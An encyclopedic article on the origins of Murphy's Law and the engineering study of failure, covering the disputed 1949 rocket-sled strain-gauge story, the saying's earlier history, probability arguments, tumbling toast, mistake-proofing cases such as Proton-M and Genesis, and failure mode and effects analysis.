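# Murphy's Law and the study of failure in complex systems

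## The origin of Murphy's Law and the basic terms of failure

Murphy's Law is the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. Most people use it as a joke about bad luck, but many engineers treat it as a working rule and assume that sooner or later someone will make every mistake the design permits. The rule is part of the wider study of failure in complex systems, which covers how machines and organisations with many interacting parts break down and what can be done about it. Reliability engineers list the ways parts can fail and calculate the odds. Sociologists have studied the organisations that run dangerous technology, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems make accidents inevitable. More recently, researchers have asked how much of this applies to artificial intelligence.

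The usual story is that Murphy's Law originated in the Californian desert in 1949, when a set of sensors on a rocket sled gave no reading. The story is a shaky account of where the phrase came from, but the mishap is a useful example of a failure because it was small and simple enough to illustrate nearly all the basic terms.

### The rocket sled at Muroc

In the late 1940s John Paul Stapp, an Air Force doctor, ran a research programme called Project MX981 at Muroc, a desert airfield that became Edwards Air Force Base in December 1949, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards' History*. The Air Force wanted to know how violent a stop a pilot could survive. Aircraft designers worked to a limit of 18 G, or 18 times the force of gravity, but some wartime crashes suggested that the true limit was higher. David Hill, who was in charge of the equipment that collected the test data, described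 the set-up to Nick Spark in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 1 of 4)*, a 2003 series based on interviews with the surviving participants. The aircraft company Northrop mounted rockets on a sled, which ran down half a mile of track at up to about 200 miles per hour and then hit hydraulic brakes that stopped it in less than a second. A dummy took the first 35 rides. Stapp took the next one, in December 1947, and within a few months he had gone from 10 G to nearly 35 G.

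Edward Murphy was an Air Force captain and engineer at Wright Field in Ohio. Stapp's team doubted the accuracy of the sled's accelerometers, and Murphy offered a second way to measure the force, using strain gauges. A strain gauge is a sensor whose electrical resistance changes as the surface beneath it stretches or shrinks. George Nichols, Northrop's project manager, explained the idea to Spark in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 2 of 4)*. Murphy proposed putting gauges at two positions on each of the two clamps on the rider's harness. When the sled stopped, the rider's weight would bend the clamps, and the amount of bending would give the force.

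The gauges sat in circuits called bridges, which combine several readings into one, and there were two ways to wire them. A simplified version shows why the choice mattered. When a clamp bends, one face stretches and the opposite face shrinks. When the strap merely pulls on it, both faces stretch. Write *b* for the strain from bending and *t* for the strain from the pull, and the two faces register *t* + *b* and *t* − *b*. A circuit that subtracts the second from the first gives 2*b*, the bending alone. A circuit that adds them gives 2*t*, and the bending disappears. On Nichols's account someone had wired all the bridges in the second way. The run took place, and the record showed a flat line at zero. (Nichols did not explain why the pull of the strap left no trace either.)

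Hill and Nichols agree on that much, and Murphy's version is close to it, but the three accounts conflict on almost everything else. Murphy had died before Spark began his research, but Murphy's son found a tape of a radio interview his father gave in about the early 1980s. Spark compares it with the other two accounts in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 4 of 4)*.

| | Hill | Nichols | Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
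| Number of gauges | four | four | six |
| Rider | Stapp | a chimpanzee | Stapp |
| What was wrong | gauges fitted backwards at the track | bridges miswired before delivery | gauges mounted 90 degrees off |
| Who was to blame | one of Hill's two assistants | Murphy, or his assistant at Wright Field | partly Murphy himself, whose drawings left the orientation open |
| Where Murphy was | at the base | at the base | in Ohio, until Stapp telephoned |
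| Who coined the phrase | the crew reworded Murphy's remark | the Northrop team together | Stapp |

Some of the witnesses also contradicted themselves. Nichols told Spark that the phrase was a group effort, but he took sole credit for it in a letter that the humorist Arthur Bloch printed in a 1977 book of such laws and that Meaningful Maths' *Murphy’s Law* (2023) reproduces. Murphy credited Stapp on the radio and apparently credited Nichols in conversation with the writer Lawrence Peter. An admiring profile of Murphy by Forward (1983), in *MURPHY LIVES!*, gives a higher count of sensors, sixteen, all glued on the wrong way, and also credits Nichols with naming the law. In a letter that appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Murphy’s Law*, Murphy's son described a different fault: sensors that should have switched on at the start of the run were connected so that they switched off. All of these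 people were recalling or passing on an event from decades earlier, and several of them had quarrelled about it in the meantime.

Of the disputed points, only the passenger's identity has much outside evidence. Craig Ryan's biography of Stapp, as summarised in Fourmilab's *Sonic Wind*, records that the Air Force ordered Stapp to stop human runs after his early rides, that he obtained thirty chimpanzees and carried on with them, and that he had permission to use human riders again by September 1949. If the gauges failed in the summer of 1949, as Spark's research suggests, the passenger was more likely a chimpanzee than a human. This supports Nichols's memory, but only weakly, because nobody has produced a dated record of the run.

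### What failed, and in what sense

The dispute over blame is partly about where the fault lay. A *fault* is a defect in a part, a program or an instruction, whether or not it has had any effect yet. Nichols placed the fault in the wiring, while Murphy placed it earlier, in drawings that did not show the builders that only one orientation would work. Both can be right, since a defective instruction can lead to a defective part. If Nichols is right, the miswired bridge was already faulty on the bench at Wright Field, and it would have stayed faulty but harmless as long as nobody used it to measure anything.

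A *failure* is an event in which a part or a system stops doing what it is required to do. The gauges failed when the sled braked and the line stayed flat. Accounts differ on whether the measuring system as a whole also failed. Nichols thought the loss unimportant because other instruments had recorded the run. If so, some parts failed but the whole system did not. In Murphy's version, Stapp rang to complain that he had risked his neck and had no data to show for it, which would mean the whole system failed.

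A part can fail in more than one way, and each way is called a *failure mode*. A valve can stick open or shut. A strain gauge can go dead, as these did, or it can give a believable but wrong reading. A dead gauge is often the less harmful failure, even though it looks worse, because the crew notices it. Stapp's team fitted the gauges without calibrating them, so there was a real chance that a working gauge would have the wrong sensitivity and record a force that no rider had felt.

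None of this hurt anyone. Harm requires a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. The sled had many hazards. For example, its rockets sat behind Stapp with nothing shielding his back, which would matter only if one misfired. An *accident* is an unintended event that causes harm or loss. The project had one on the dummy's first trip, when the main and emergency brakes both failed and the sled shot off into the desert. Stapp's cracked ribs and broken wrists are harder to classify, because he chose to ride the sled knowing roughly what the brakes would do to him.

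*Reliability* is the probability that a part or system works as intended for a stated time under stated conditions. In symbols, R(*t*) is the probability that no failure has occurred by time *t*. A vacuum tube with a reliability of 0.99 over one sled run will fail, on average, once in a hundred runs. Hill's instruments were full of vacuum tubes, which tended to fail without warning, and by his account his equipment was not very reliable.

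*Safety* means freedom from unacceptable harm, and people often confuse it with reliability. The dead gauges were unreliable but posed no danger to the rider. Stapp spent much of his later career on the opposite problem, a reliable part that is dangerous. The rigid steering column in American cars of the 1950s worked for the life of the vehicle but tended to impale the driver in a crash. This could happen without any part failing, so a more reliable column would not have saved anyone.

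The engineer's standard protection against failure is *redundancy*, or having more than one part that can do the same job. The emergency brakes were redundant with the main ones, and the strain gauges were partly redundant with the accelerometers. For Nichols, this was the whole point of the law. He told Spark that the law made him go through a system part by part and ask whether the system would still work if that part failed. If it wouldn't, the part is a *single point of failure*, and the usual remedy is to add a backup.

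### Why four gauges failed together

A spare part works as a backup only if it does not fail along with the part it backs up. Both sets of brakes failed on the dummy's first ride, and all of Murphy's gauges failed at once.

Spark, retelling Nichols's story, calls this bad luck: the technician had an even chance of wiring each gauge correctly and got all four wrong. The arithmetic behind that remark depends on an assumption. Two events are *independent* if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and only then is the probability of both equal to the product of the two separate probabilities. If each gauge was an independent toss of a coin, the probability of four errors is

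½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16.

A probability of 1/16 is low, but not extraordinarily so. However, a technician wiring four identical gauges decides what the drawing means and wires all four the same way. If the drawing is ambiguous and he has an even chance of reading it correctly, the probability that all four are wrong is ½. Four identical errors are therefore eight times as probable if he makes one decision as if he makes four independent ones.

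The disputed number of gauges makes little difference to this conclusion. Independent errors would make all of Murphy's six gauges wrong once in 64 times, and all of Forward's sixteen once in 65,536. The probability for a single misread drawing stays at ½ however many gauges there were, so each additional gauge makes independent errors a less credible explanation. The conclusion also doesn't depend much on the even chance of error. If the technician was competent and made such mistakes only one time in ten, four independent errors would occur once in 10,000 attempts, compared with once in ten for a single misreading repeated four times.

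Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail from one shared cause rather than independently. By Murphy's own account, the cause was that his drawings had not specified the orientation. His version is the least flattering to him of the three and best explains the pattern, which is some reason to believe it. This does not prove that the drawings were at fault, because a technician with a firm but mistaken idea of how a bridge works would have produced the same result from perfect drawings.

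A fifth gauge built by the same man from the same sheet would therefore have been almost useless. Testing a single gauge before the run would have exposed the error in all of them. Nichols blamed Murphy for neither testing the gauges nor allowing time to calibrate them. But by his own account, Nichols had proposed calibrating them, and Stapp had overruled him because Stapp wanted to see how they worked. Errors like this can also be prevented by design. Forward reports that Murphy, in later life, advised checking whether any part of a new piece of equipment could go in backwards or any two wires could be crossed, and then making those mistakes difficult or, better, impossible.

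### How old the saying is

Spark concludes that the law was undeniably named in honour of Ed Murphy, but the written record does not support that much confidence. The saying is certainly older than the sled, and the name probably is too.

The etymology site Wordorigins, in *Murphy's Law* (2022), traces nearly the modern wording to a March 1862 article in *The Economist*, which said that lawyers take a gloomy view of business because they see only the ventures that fail. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan made a related remark about repeated trials in 1866. The first known use in engineering is by Alfred Holt, who reviewed the progress of steam shipping for the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1877–78 and observed that "anything that can go wrong at sea generally does go wrong sooner or later". Nichols took the law as a reason to add spare parts, while Holt took it as a reason to leave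 them out, and the disagreement between these positions continues. Holt argued that too many parts were almost as bad as too few, since equipment for rare emergencies was seldom available when wanted and distracted the ship's engineer from the essentials.

Stage magicians had the saying too. Nevil Maskelyne wrote in June 1908 that on any special occasion, such as the first public performance of a trick, everything that can go wrong will. World Wide Words' *Murphy's Law* (2003) adds two more examples in a later note, and like Maskelyne's, neither mentions a Murphy. A 1913 magazine already described a version of the saying as old among conjurers, and George Orwell wrote in a wartime diary entry that if there was a wrong thing to do, it would be done, infallibly.

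### Who Murphy was

The name first appears in print in May 1951, in a monograph on the psychology of physical scientists by the psychologist Anne Roe. She showed her subjects pictures and asked for a story about each. One physicist, looking at a picture that reminded him of church buildings, gave a rambling answer that led to the second law of thermodynamics and "Murphy's law", which he gave as "If anything can go wrong it will". He said he had always liked it and had been told "that" by an architect.

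Roe did not name the man she interviewed. In January 2009, Stephen Goranson, who has pursued the question for years on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, at first suspected a Michigan physicist called Horace Richard Crane. Goranson (2009), in *possible ID of "Murphy's Law" user in 1951/1949-50*, also mentions a third physicist, I. C. Cornog, who used the name in 1952. Roe's papers in Philadelphia then showed that the speaker was Howard Percy Robertson, a mathematician and physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Roe wrote to Robertson on 13 December 1948 to ask for an interview, and he answered on 16 December that he would be available for the next three months, according to Goranson (2009), in *"Murphy's law" interview, likely early 1949*. Roe also noted his age as 46, and he turned 46 on 27 January 1949. Goranson concluded that the interview took place on or after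 that day, and probably before the middle of March, in a message that Shapiro (2021) recirculated in *correction "Murphy's Law" 1943, not*. Spark dates the sled incident to June 1949 or later.

If both dates hold, the name was in use before Captain Murphy's gauges failed. Goranson (2026), in *minor Murphy's Law note*, states flatly that Edward Murphy was not the origin. The evidence favors his view but is too weak to justify that certainty. The latest date for the interview is inferred from an offer of availability, and the interview may have been postponed. The date of the sled run comes from memories. Nichols's letter gives only the year 1949, and Baker, in *Antedating of the Term "Murphy's Law"*, refers to the episode as a 1948 incident. Moving either date by a few months could reverse the order, and Robertson's institute was only about sixty miles from the track, so the name could have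 reached him from the sled crew. Robertson's remark that he had *always* liked the law counts against this, since it would be an odd thing to say of a joke a few weeks old. The architect is weaker evidence because, as the posting *"Murphy's law" 1951 and 1952* points out, "that" may refer to an earlier part of Robertson's story instead of the law.

Another possible source of the name is Orlando J. Murphy of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Language Log's *Which Murphy?* quotes an essay by the physicist William R. Bennett Jr., whose father worked during the Second World War on SIGSALY, a secret system for scrambling telephone calls at the highest level of Allied command. According to Bennett, Murphy designed circuits for the project and declared that complicated systems would always break down in the worst way under the worst conditions. Bennett's father wrote a short history of the remark after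 the war, but a journal rejected it. The project stayed secret until 1976, which would explain why Orlando Murphy got no credit. Robertson also did secret war work and knew people in encrypted communications, so the remark could plausibly have reached him, and Goranson has suggested that a circuit designer might pass for an "architect". But Robertson was looking at a picture of a building when he used the word. The claim rests on Bennett's recollection of what his father told him, and nobody has found the rejected note.

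Others have tried to find earlier uses of the name. A published letter dated 1943 seemed to contain one, but the letter's author told Goranson that he had added the phrase when he transcribed the letter decades later.

Hill and Nichols both said that Stapp made the law public at a press conference at Edwards some weeks after the incident. When reporters asked why nobody had been badly hurt, he reportedly replied that his team worked with Murphy's Law in mind. Articles and advertisements supposedly followed soon afterwards. Wordorigins reports that no researcher has found any evidence of a press conference at which Stapp or his team mentioned the law, and World Wide Words adds that nobody connected it with Captain Murphy until the 1970s. Reporters may overlook a good remark, but one that attracted wide press interest should have left some trace in print. There is evidence that Stapp used the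 phrase, since Lloyd Mallan's 1955 book *Men, Rockets and Space Rats* calls it Stapp's favourite parody of a scientific law.

The simplest explanation is that the sled crew already knew the joke, or picked it up around that time, and couldn't resist using it when an officer named Murphy arrived with miswired instruments. The Muroc incident would then be real but not the origin of the joke. This is a guess, and a dated letter in Robertson's or Stapp's papers could disprove it.

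It is much clearer how the phrase reached working engineers. In May 1955 the *Aviation Mechanics Bulletin*, a safety publication for aircraft maintenance crews, ran a headline about "backward" mechanics who proved Murphy's Law. Military magazines copied the bulletin's wording in 1956: "If an aircraft part can be installed incorrectly, someone will install it that way." That year the US Navy's safety magazine *Approach* made Murphy's Law the title of a regular column, and its writers began calling such a mistake "a Murphy." The November 1956 issue described one in the fuel control of a jet engine. A rubber sealing ring belonged in a machined groove, but it could also be put against the face of the cover, and somebody had done so. The pilot of an A4D was at 1,000 feet when another pilot radioed that he could see flames around the rear of the fuselage. The A4D pilot shut down the engine and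 landed on an airfield. Two other aircraft models with the same engine had caught fire in flight for the same reason.

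## What Murphy's Law claims, and in which sense it is true

Whether Murphy's Law is true depends on how it is read. It is false if it means that everything that can go wrong does so on every occasion, but close to a theorem if it means that anything that can go wrong eventually will, given a very large number of occasions. Many scientists think its reputation rests on selective memory, although some of its best-known examples have a physical or mathematical cause. Engineers mostly use it as a design rule, which can be good or bad advice but not true or false.

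### Every occasion

The literal claim is easy to refute. The brakes on Stapp's sled failed on the dummy's first trip, but they later worked well enough for Stapp to ride the sled and survive. The claim also contradicts itself, because some failures rule out others. A valve cannot be stuck open and stuck shut at the same time.

Murphy's Law predicts nothing if its defenders say that it stops working whenever someone checks it, because it is then compatible with every possible result. In *Tumbling toast, Murphy's Law and the fundamental constants*, the science journalist Robert Matthews (1995) half-seriously raises the possibility that the law might ruin any attempt to demonstrate it.

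### Enough occasions

Augustus De Morgan's version from 1866 holds up much better. *A Budget of Murphy's Law* (Goranson, 2019) quotes him as writing, in a discussion of chance events such as coin tosses, that "what-ever can happen will happen if we make trials enough". De Morgan's sentence applies to good and bad outcomes alike, and it includes a condition that Murphy's Law leaves out, which is that there must be enough trials. With enough tosses, for example, a run of twenty heads will turn up. In comments on Language Log, Goranson suggests that "Murphy" is a garbled "De Morgan", though the main evidence for this is the resemblance between the names.

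The arithmetic behind De Morgan's remark is short. Suppose an event has probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it does not happen on one trial is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it does not happen on any of *n* trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that it happens at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As long as *p* is above zero, P approaches 1 as *n* grows. For a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per flight, the formula gives these results:

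| Number of flights | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | about 5% |
| 693,000 | about 50% |
| 3 million | about 95% |
| 30 million | all but certain |

One aircraft might make 50,000 flights in its life, so a mechanic who looked after it throughout would probably never see the failure and might reasonably doubt that it could happen. The manufacturer of a fleet that makes 30 million flights with the same part should expect the failure about 30 times, and the chance of avoiding it entirely is roughly one in ten trillion. One person's long experience without a failure is therefore poor evidence that a rare failure cannot happen.

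The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, and without that assumption an event can be possible on every trial and still never happen. Suppose the chance is 1/4 on the first trial, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and in general 1/(*n* + 1)² on trial *n*. The probability of getting through the first *N* trials unharmed is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(*N* + 1)²).

Each factor equals *n*(*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1)², so the product starts (1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4). Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (*N* + 2)/(2(*N* + 1)), and this tends to ½ as *N* grows. So even over an endless series of trials, the event has a 50% chance of never happening.

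Whether the event must eventually happen depends on the sum of its chances over all the trials. For any probability *p*, 1 − *p* is no greater than e^(−*p*), so the probability that the event never happens in *N* independent trials is at most e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of its chances in those trials. If *S* grows without limit as trials are added, this probability falls to zero and De Morgan is right. (This result is part of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma.) If *S* approaches a finite value, and no single trial makes the event certain, there is some chance that the event never happens. In the example above, the sum approaches about 0.645. If the chance fell more slowly, as 1/(*n* + 1), the sum would grow without limit and the probability of avoiding the event in *N* trials would be 1/(*N* + 1), which goes to zero.

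Engineers learn from experience, so a well-run system tends to get safer with use. Whether a given accident is bound to happen in the long run then depends on how fast the danger shrinks as well as whether any remains. Most systems also go out of service long before they reach that long run.

The formula's other assumption is that errors are independent. A shared drawing can make this false, as it may have done with Murphy's gauges. Suppose a thousand aircraft are built from one drawing, and there is a one in ten chance that it misleads everyone who uses it. If we apply the formula with a 10% chance of error for each aircraft, at least one miswired part is almost certain. The actual probability is 10%, but if the drawing does mislead, all thousand aircraft have the fault.

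### Memory and selection

None of this explains why people feel that the law applies to *them*, at the worst moment, far more often than by chance. The usual scientific explanation is that they notice and remember the bad cases. The biologist Richard Dawkins gives the example of aircraft noise during filming. There are always aircraft in the sky, but a film crew notices them only when one spoils a take. The statistician David Hand points out that with so many opportunities for mishaps, even improbable ones will happen now and then, and that people remember these and forget the times when nothing went wrong. The 1862 remark in *The Economist* about gloomy lawyers rests on the same point.

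Even a moderate bias in memory can have a large effect. Suppose toast lands butter-down half the time, and someone remembers every bad landing but only one good landing in four. Out of 100 falls, that person remembers 50 bad landings and about 12 good ones, and will sincerely report that toast lands butter-down four times in five.

If memory is the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when someone counts. In 1991 a BBC television programme had people toss buttered bread into the air 300 times in a variety of situations. Matthews reports that the results were statistically indistinguishable from an even split between butter-side up and butter-side down. With 300 tosses, a true butter-side-down rate of 60% or more would very probably have shown up, so the result seemed to confirm that memory was the whole explanation.

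### Falling toast

The BBC tested toast by throwing it into the air, but toast usually falls by sliding off a plate or a table. Matthews (2001), in *Breakfast at Murphy's (or why the toast lands butter-side down)*, recalls a June 1994 letter to *New Scientist* in which a reader, Colin Morgan, said that a slice falling off a plate has no time to make a full turn before it lands. Matthews at first assumed that Morgan had not repeated his experiment often enough, but when Matthews tried it with a paperback, the book kept landing face down.

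In his 1995 paper Matthews worked out the mechanics. A slice pushed slowly over an edge starts to tip once its centre has moved a small distance past the edge. Its weight then turns it about the edge until it slips off, and it keeps spinning at roughly the same rate as it falls. Write *a* for half the length of the slice, *h* for the height of the table and *ηa* for the overhang at which the slice goes. If *η* is small, the angle through which the slice turns during the fall is at most about

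√(12*η*(*h*/*a* − 2)) radians.

Matthews cut a piece 10 cm long from a standard white loaf and measured the overhang at which it fell off a kitchen board. For toast, *η* was about 0.015, an overhang of less than a millimetre. With a table 75 cm high, the formula gives a rotation of about 1.5 radians, or 88 degrees, during the fall. The slice may already have tilted by up to 90 degrees before it left the table, so it makes half a turn at most. To land butter side up, it would need three-quarters of a turn, which would require it to stay on the table until the overhang reached about 3 mm.

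The butter makes little difference, because it adds about 4 g to a 35 g slice and forms a thin layer. Height matters much more, but the table would have to be about 3 metres tall for the toast to land butter side up. Matthews argues, somewhat playfully, that no human-like creature could use such a table, because anything on two legs and much taller than 3 metres would risk a fatal blow to the head whenever it fell over. He derives that limit from the fundamental constants of physics. His practical advice is to swipe the toast forward quickly as it slides off. A slice that leaves the table faster than about 1.6 metres per second has no time to tip and lands butter side up.

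All this was calculated from measurements of friction and overhang, without counting landings. Landings were counted in 2001, when more than 1,000 British schoolchildren let toast slide off plates over 21,000 times in a project set up by the butter maker Lurpak. Matthews helped design the three tests and reported the results in the *Telegraph*. Buttered toast landed butter-down in 62% of almost 10,000 trials. Dry toast with a letter B on one side landed B-down 58% of the time. In more than 2,000 drops from above 8 feet, the figure was 47%.

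The 62% can't be chance, since the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is rarely more than one percentage point from 50%. The other results support Matthews's explanation less clearly than he suggests. The fall from 62% to 58% without butter is also larger than chance would easily produce in samples of this size. Butter may matter slightly, or children who expected a mess may have handled or recorded the buttered slices differently. The result from above 8 feet is only modestly below 50%. The children reported their own results through a website, with no independent observer.

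*A closer look at tumbling toast* (Bacon, Heald and James, 2001) reports that the way a board about the size of a slice of toast lands after falling from a 76 cm table depends on its initial overhang. According to the main result, reprinted in Science Frontiers, the board lands butter-down, ignoring any bounce, if the overhang is between 0 and 0.8 cm or between 2.7 and 5.1 cm, and butter-up in between. If every overhang up to 5.1 cm were equally likely, the board would land butter-down 63% of the time, close to the children's 62%. The match is probably a coincidence, because there is no reason to think that toast leaves a plate in that way.

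Probability also supports pessimism in some cases. Times Higher Education reports Matthews's finding that if half the socks in a drawer disappear at random, only a quarter of the complete pairs survive, because a pair survives only if both socks do, and ½ × ½ = ¼. Similarly, if your supermarket queue and the ones on either side are equally likely to be the fastest, one of your neighbours will beat you two times in three. Both results are due to chance, since there are more ways for things to turn out badly than well.

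Selective memory therefore explains only some of the law's reputation. The toast result also suggests some caution about debunking, since the BBC's count was probably accurate but had very little bearing on how toast falls at breakfast.

### A rule for designers

Engineers who use Murphy's Law as a working rule expect errors and change the design to make them impossible. This attitude is older than the name. Wordorigins quotes a 1929 article on boat engines whose writer, out of "cautious pessimism", expected every possible fault to occur, so he had the water pump overhauled before running the engine.

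Murphy's Law is too gloomy as a forecast, but it can still be sensible as a policy. Suppose mechanics fit a part backwards once in 10,000 times, the manufacturer expects the part to be fitted 20,000 times, and each error costs $1 million. The expected loss is $2 million, so it is worth paying up to $100 per part to rule out the error. Changing the part's shape so that it fits only one way may cost a few cents. The policy makes even more sense when someone is looking for the weak point, as a burglar does with a lock.

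The simplest way to rule out an error is asymmetry. A plug with unevenly spaced pins enters its socket only one way round, and a SIM card has one corner cut off so it lies flat in its tray in only one position. The opposite solution is a symmetrical plug that works either way up. Manufacturers call such methods mistake-proofing, or *poka-yoke*, a term associated with the Japanese industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo. A weaker form exposes the error immediately instead of preventing it. If an assembler starts with exactly the right number of screws in a tray, a leftover screw means one is missing from the product.

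### Sensors the wrong way up

Russia's Proton-M rocket had some protection of this kind, but not enough. On 2 July 2013 a Proton took off from Baikonur in Kazakhstan with three navigation satellites, swung wildly from side to side, and hit the ground about half a minute later. *Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (Zak, 2013) reports that investigators found a technician had mounted three of the rocket's angular velocity sensors upside down. These sensors measured how fast the rocket was turning about its yaw axis, which is roughly to the left or right.

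An upside-down sensor is worse than a failed one in this position. A control system steers against any turn it detects. In a simplified model where *ω* is the rate of turn and *k* is the strength of the response, a correctly mounted sensor gives d*ω*/d*t* = −*kω*, and the turn dies away. An upside-down sensor changes the sign, giving d*ω*/d*t* = +*kω*, so every correction makes the turn faster.

The designers had foreseen the mistake. Each sensor had an arrow meant to point to the top of the rocket, and the mounting plate had two guide pins for positioning it. But the plate had no matching arrow, and the technician, who was working through hatches half a metre wide, could with some force fasten a sensor without the pins entering their holes. The colour-coded cables still reached the right sockets. The technician, his supervisor and a quality inspector all signed the assembly log in November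 2011, and electrical tests found nothing because the circuits worked. The official commission concluded that the existing ground checks could not have detected the error, according to Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013). The flight computer could not identify a bad sensor by comparing it with the others, since all three yaw sensors were wrong in the same way.

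The guide pins had made the mistake difficult, but Murphy would have preferred a design that made it impossible. The commission told the manufacturers to redesign the sensor unit and its plate so that the unit could not be installed incorrectly, and to photograph and film the work.

NASA's Genesis capsule crashed on 8 September 2004 while returning samples of the solar wind to Earth, and a better-shaped part would not have prevented it. As the atmosphere slowed the capsule, a small mass inside each of its G-switches was supposed to compress a spring and close a circuit, which would start the timer for the parachutes. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that the switches were upside down, so the masses could not compress the springs. The timer never started, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at 193 miles per hour. All four switches, including the backups, had the same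 error, according to Space.com's *Investigators Find Preliminary Cause of Genesis Crash* (2004).

The technicians had fitted the switches exactly as the drawing required, but the drawing was wrong. If the designers had used a socket that accepted only one orientation, they would presumably have copied that orientation from the same drawing, and the switches would have fitted only the wrong way round.

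A centrifuge test would have caught the inversion. Engineers on an earlier capsule, Stardust, had spun its switches in a centrifuge to check that they responded in the right direction. The Genesis team planned a similar test but replaced it with an inspection of the drawings. An electrical engineer with little experience of complex mechanical drawings compared them with Stardust's and missed the inversion. The remaining test of the unit checked only that current could flow. Managers learned of the change from a single line in two presentations, and nobody later remembered discussing it. Many of them believed the design was largely inherited from Stardust and therefore needed less checking.

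### What no one can guard against

One objection to the design rule is that nobody can follow it fully. Even a small machine can go wrong in more ways than anyone could list. Every safeguard also costs money and adds its own ways of failing, as Alfred Holt complained about over-equipped steamships. After the Genesis crash, the board already knew that one parachute had not opened, but it still worked through 103 possible failure scenarios to explain why.

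The usual reply is that engineers should rank possible failures, for example by likelihood and harm, and address the highest-ranked ones first. An aircraft manufacturer can accept a reading lamp that sometimes fails, but not a fuel line that fits the wrong outlet. On this view, the useful part of Murphy's Law is the much narrower rule that a designer should not dismiss a serious failure just because someone would have to do something stupid to cause it.

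This is a good reply, but it works only for failures that somebody has thought of. The Genesis project had a document listing the parts whose alignment was critical, but the G-switches were not on it. G-switches only have to be the right way up, and NASA's board suggested that they were left off because the engineers who write such documents are usually concerned with instruments that need *precise* alignment.

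## Listing failure modes and calculating the risk

The usual way to avoid overlooking a part is to go through all of them in order. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA, an analyst takes each part of a design, writes down the ways it can fail, and works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. The analyst then ranks the failures so that designers can deal with the worst first. FMEA more or less puts Nichols's reading of Murphy's Law into practice, using a form that the analyst fills in.

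The origin of FMEA is nearly as uncertain as that of the saying. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949, the likely year of the sled mishap, but notes that other writers give different years and organisations. The origin usually given is MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure dated 9 November 1949. In *History of FMEA*, a thread on a forum for quality engineers, a user called Jimmy123 asked who had ever seen this document, and nobody produced a copy. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written for the US military, credits NASA instead. It also reports that the vast majority of analyses at the time followed a later military standard, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980).

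### One row for each way to fail

Under the 1980 standard, analysts begin by defining what the system has to do and drawing diagrams of how its parts depend on one another. They then check each part against a fixed list of possible failures: operating too early, failing to operate when needed, working intermittently, failing to stop, cutting out during use, and continuing to run but doing its job badly. For each failure mode, they record the effect on the part itself, on the assembly that contains it, and on the whole system. They also record how the crew would notice the failure and what could compensate for it.

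Each failure mode then gets a severity category, based on the worst result it could have:

- Category I: death, or loss of a whole weapon system such as an aircraft or ship.
- Category II: severe injury, or major damage that ends the mission.
- Category III: minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission.
- Category IV: nothing worse than an unscheduled repair.

A small cooling circuit shows how this works. Two pumps sit side by side and feed water through a single valve to an engine. Pump A normally does the work, and pump B starts automatically if A stops. Either pump can supply enough water alone, but without any water the engine will overheat and wreck itself. A short version of the table might look like this:

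| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the circuit | Effect on the engine | Category | How the crew would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A | stops | pump B takes over | none | IV | alarm on pump A |
| Pump B | does not start | no reserve if A stops | none | IV | only by testing it |
| Valve | sticks closed | flow stops | wrecked by heat | II | temperature alarm |
| Valve | sticks open | crew cannot shut off the water | none while running | IV | on trying to close it |

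The table clearly shows that the valve is a single point of failure. The designers could add a second valve alongside it, or choose a type that tends to stick open instead of closed.

The pumps look harmless only because the standard's basic rule is to analyze each row's failure as if it were the only one in the system. But if nobody would notice a failure, the analyst must also consider what a second failure would do. This covers pump B, which could sit broken for months until pump A stopped and the engine was lost. The Department of Defense also required analysts to identify multiple failures with catastrophic or critical results, but this is hard to do thoroughly. A machine with 1,000 parts and three failure modes per part has 3,000 single failures, about 4.5 million pairs and about 4.5 billion triples. Nobody can fill in a row for every combination, so analysts have to pick out the ones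 that look suspicious.

The standard does not apply to software. According to its foreword, the most common criticism of these analyses was that they did little to improve designs, mainly because analysts worked apart from the designers or finished too late.

### Ranking the rows

The military method ranks failure modes with a *criticality number*, which estimates how many times a failure mode will end the mission. The formula is

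C = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*.

Here *λ* is the rate at which the part fails, *α* is the share of those failures that occur in the mode in question, *β* is the probability that such a failure ends the mission, and *t* is the length of the mission. In an example from the Reliability Analysis Center, a type of transistor fails 0.12345 times per million hours, and 9% of those failures are open circuits, or about 0.011 per million hours. If half of the open circuits would end a ten-hour mission, C is about 0.056 per million missions, or one lost mission in 18 million.

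The result looks more precise than it is, because *β* is usually the analyst's judgement. The centre warns that the numbers are subjective and useful only as a relative guide. But multiplying the four quantities makes sense, because doubling any one of them doubles the expected number of lost missions.

The car industry adopted a simpler score that lacks this property. A team rates each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, or RPN. A 10 is the worst rating, so a 10 for detection means existing checks are very unlikely to catch the problem. The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team addresses the failure modes with the highest RPNs first.

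Suppose a brake line that might burst scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and a glove box that might rattle scores 3, 4 and 5. Both have an RPN of 60, though only the brake line can kill anyone. Such ties are common because the 1,000 possible sets of scores produce only 120 different products. An RPN of 60 can come from 24 of those sets, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

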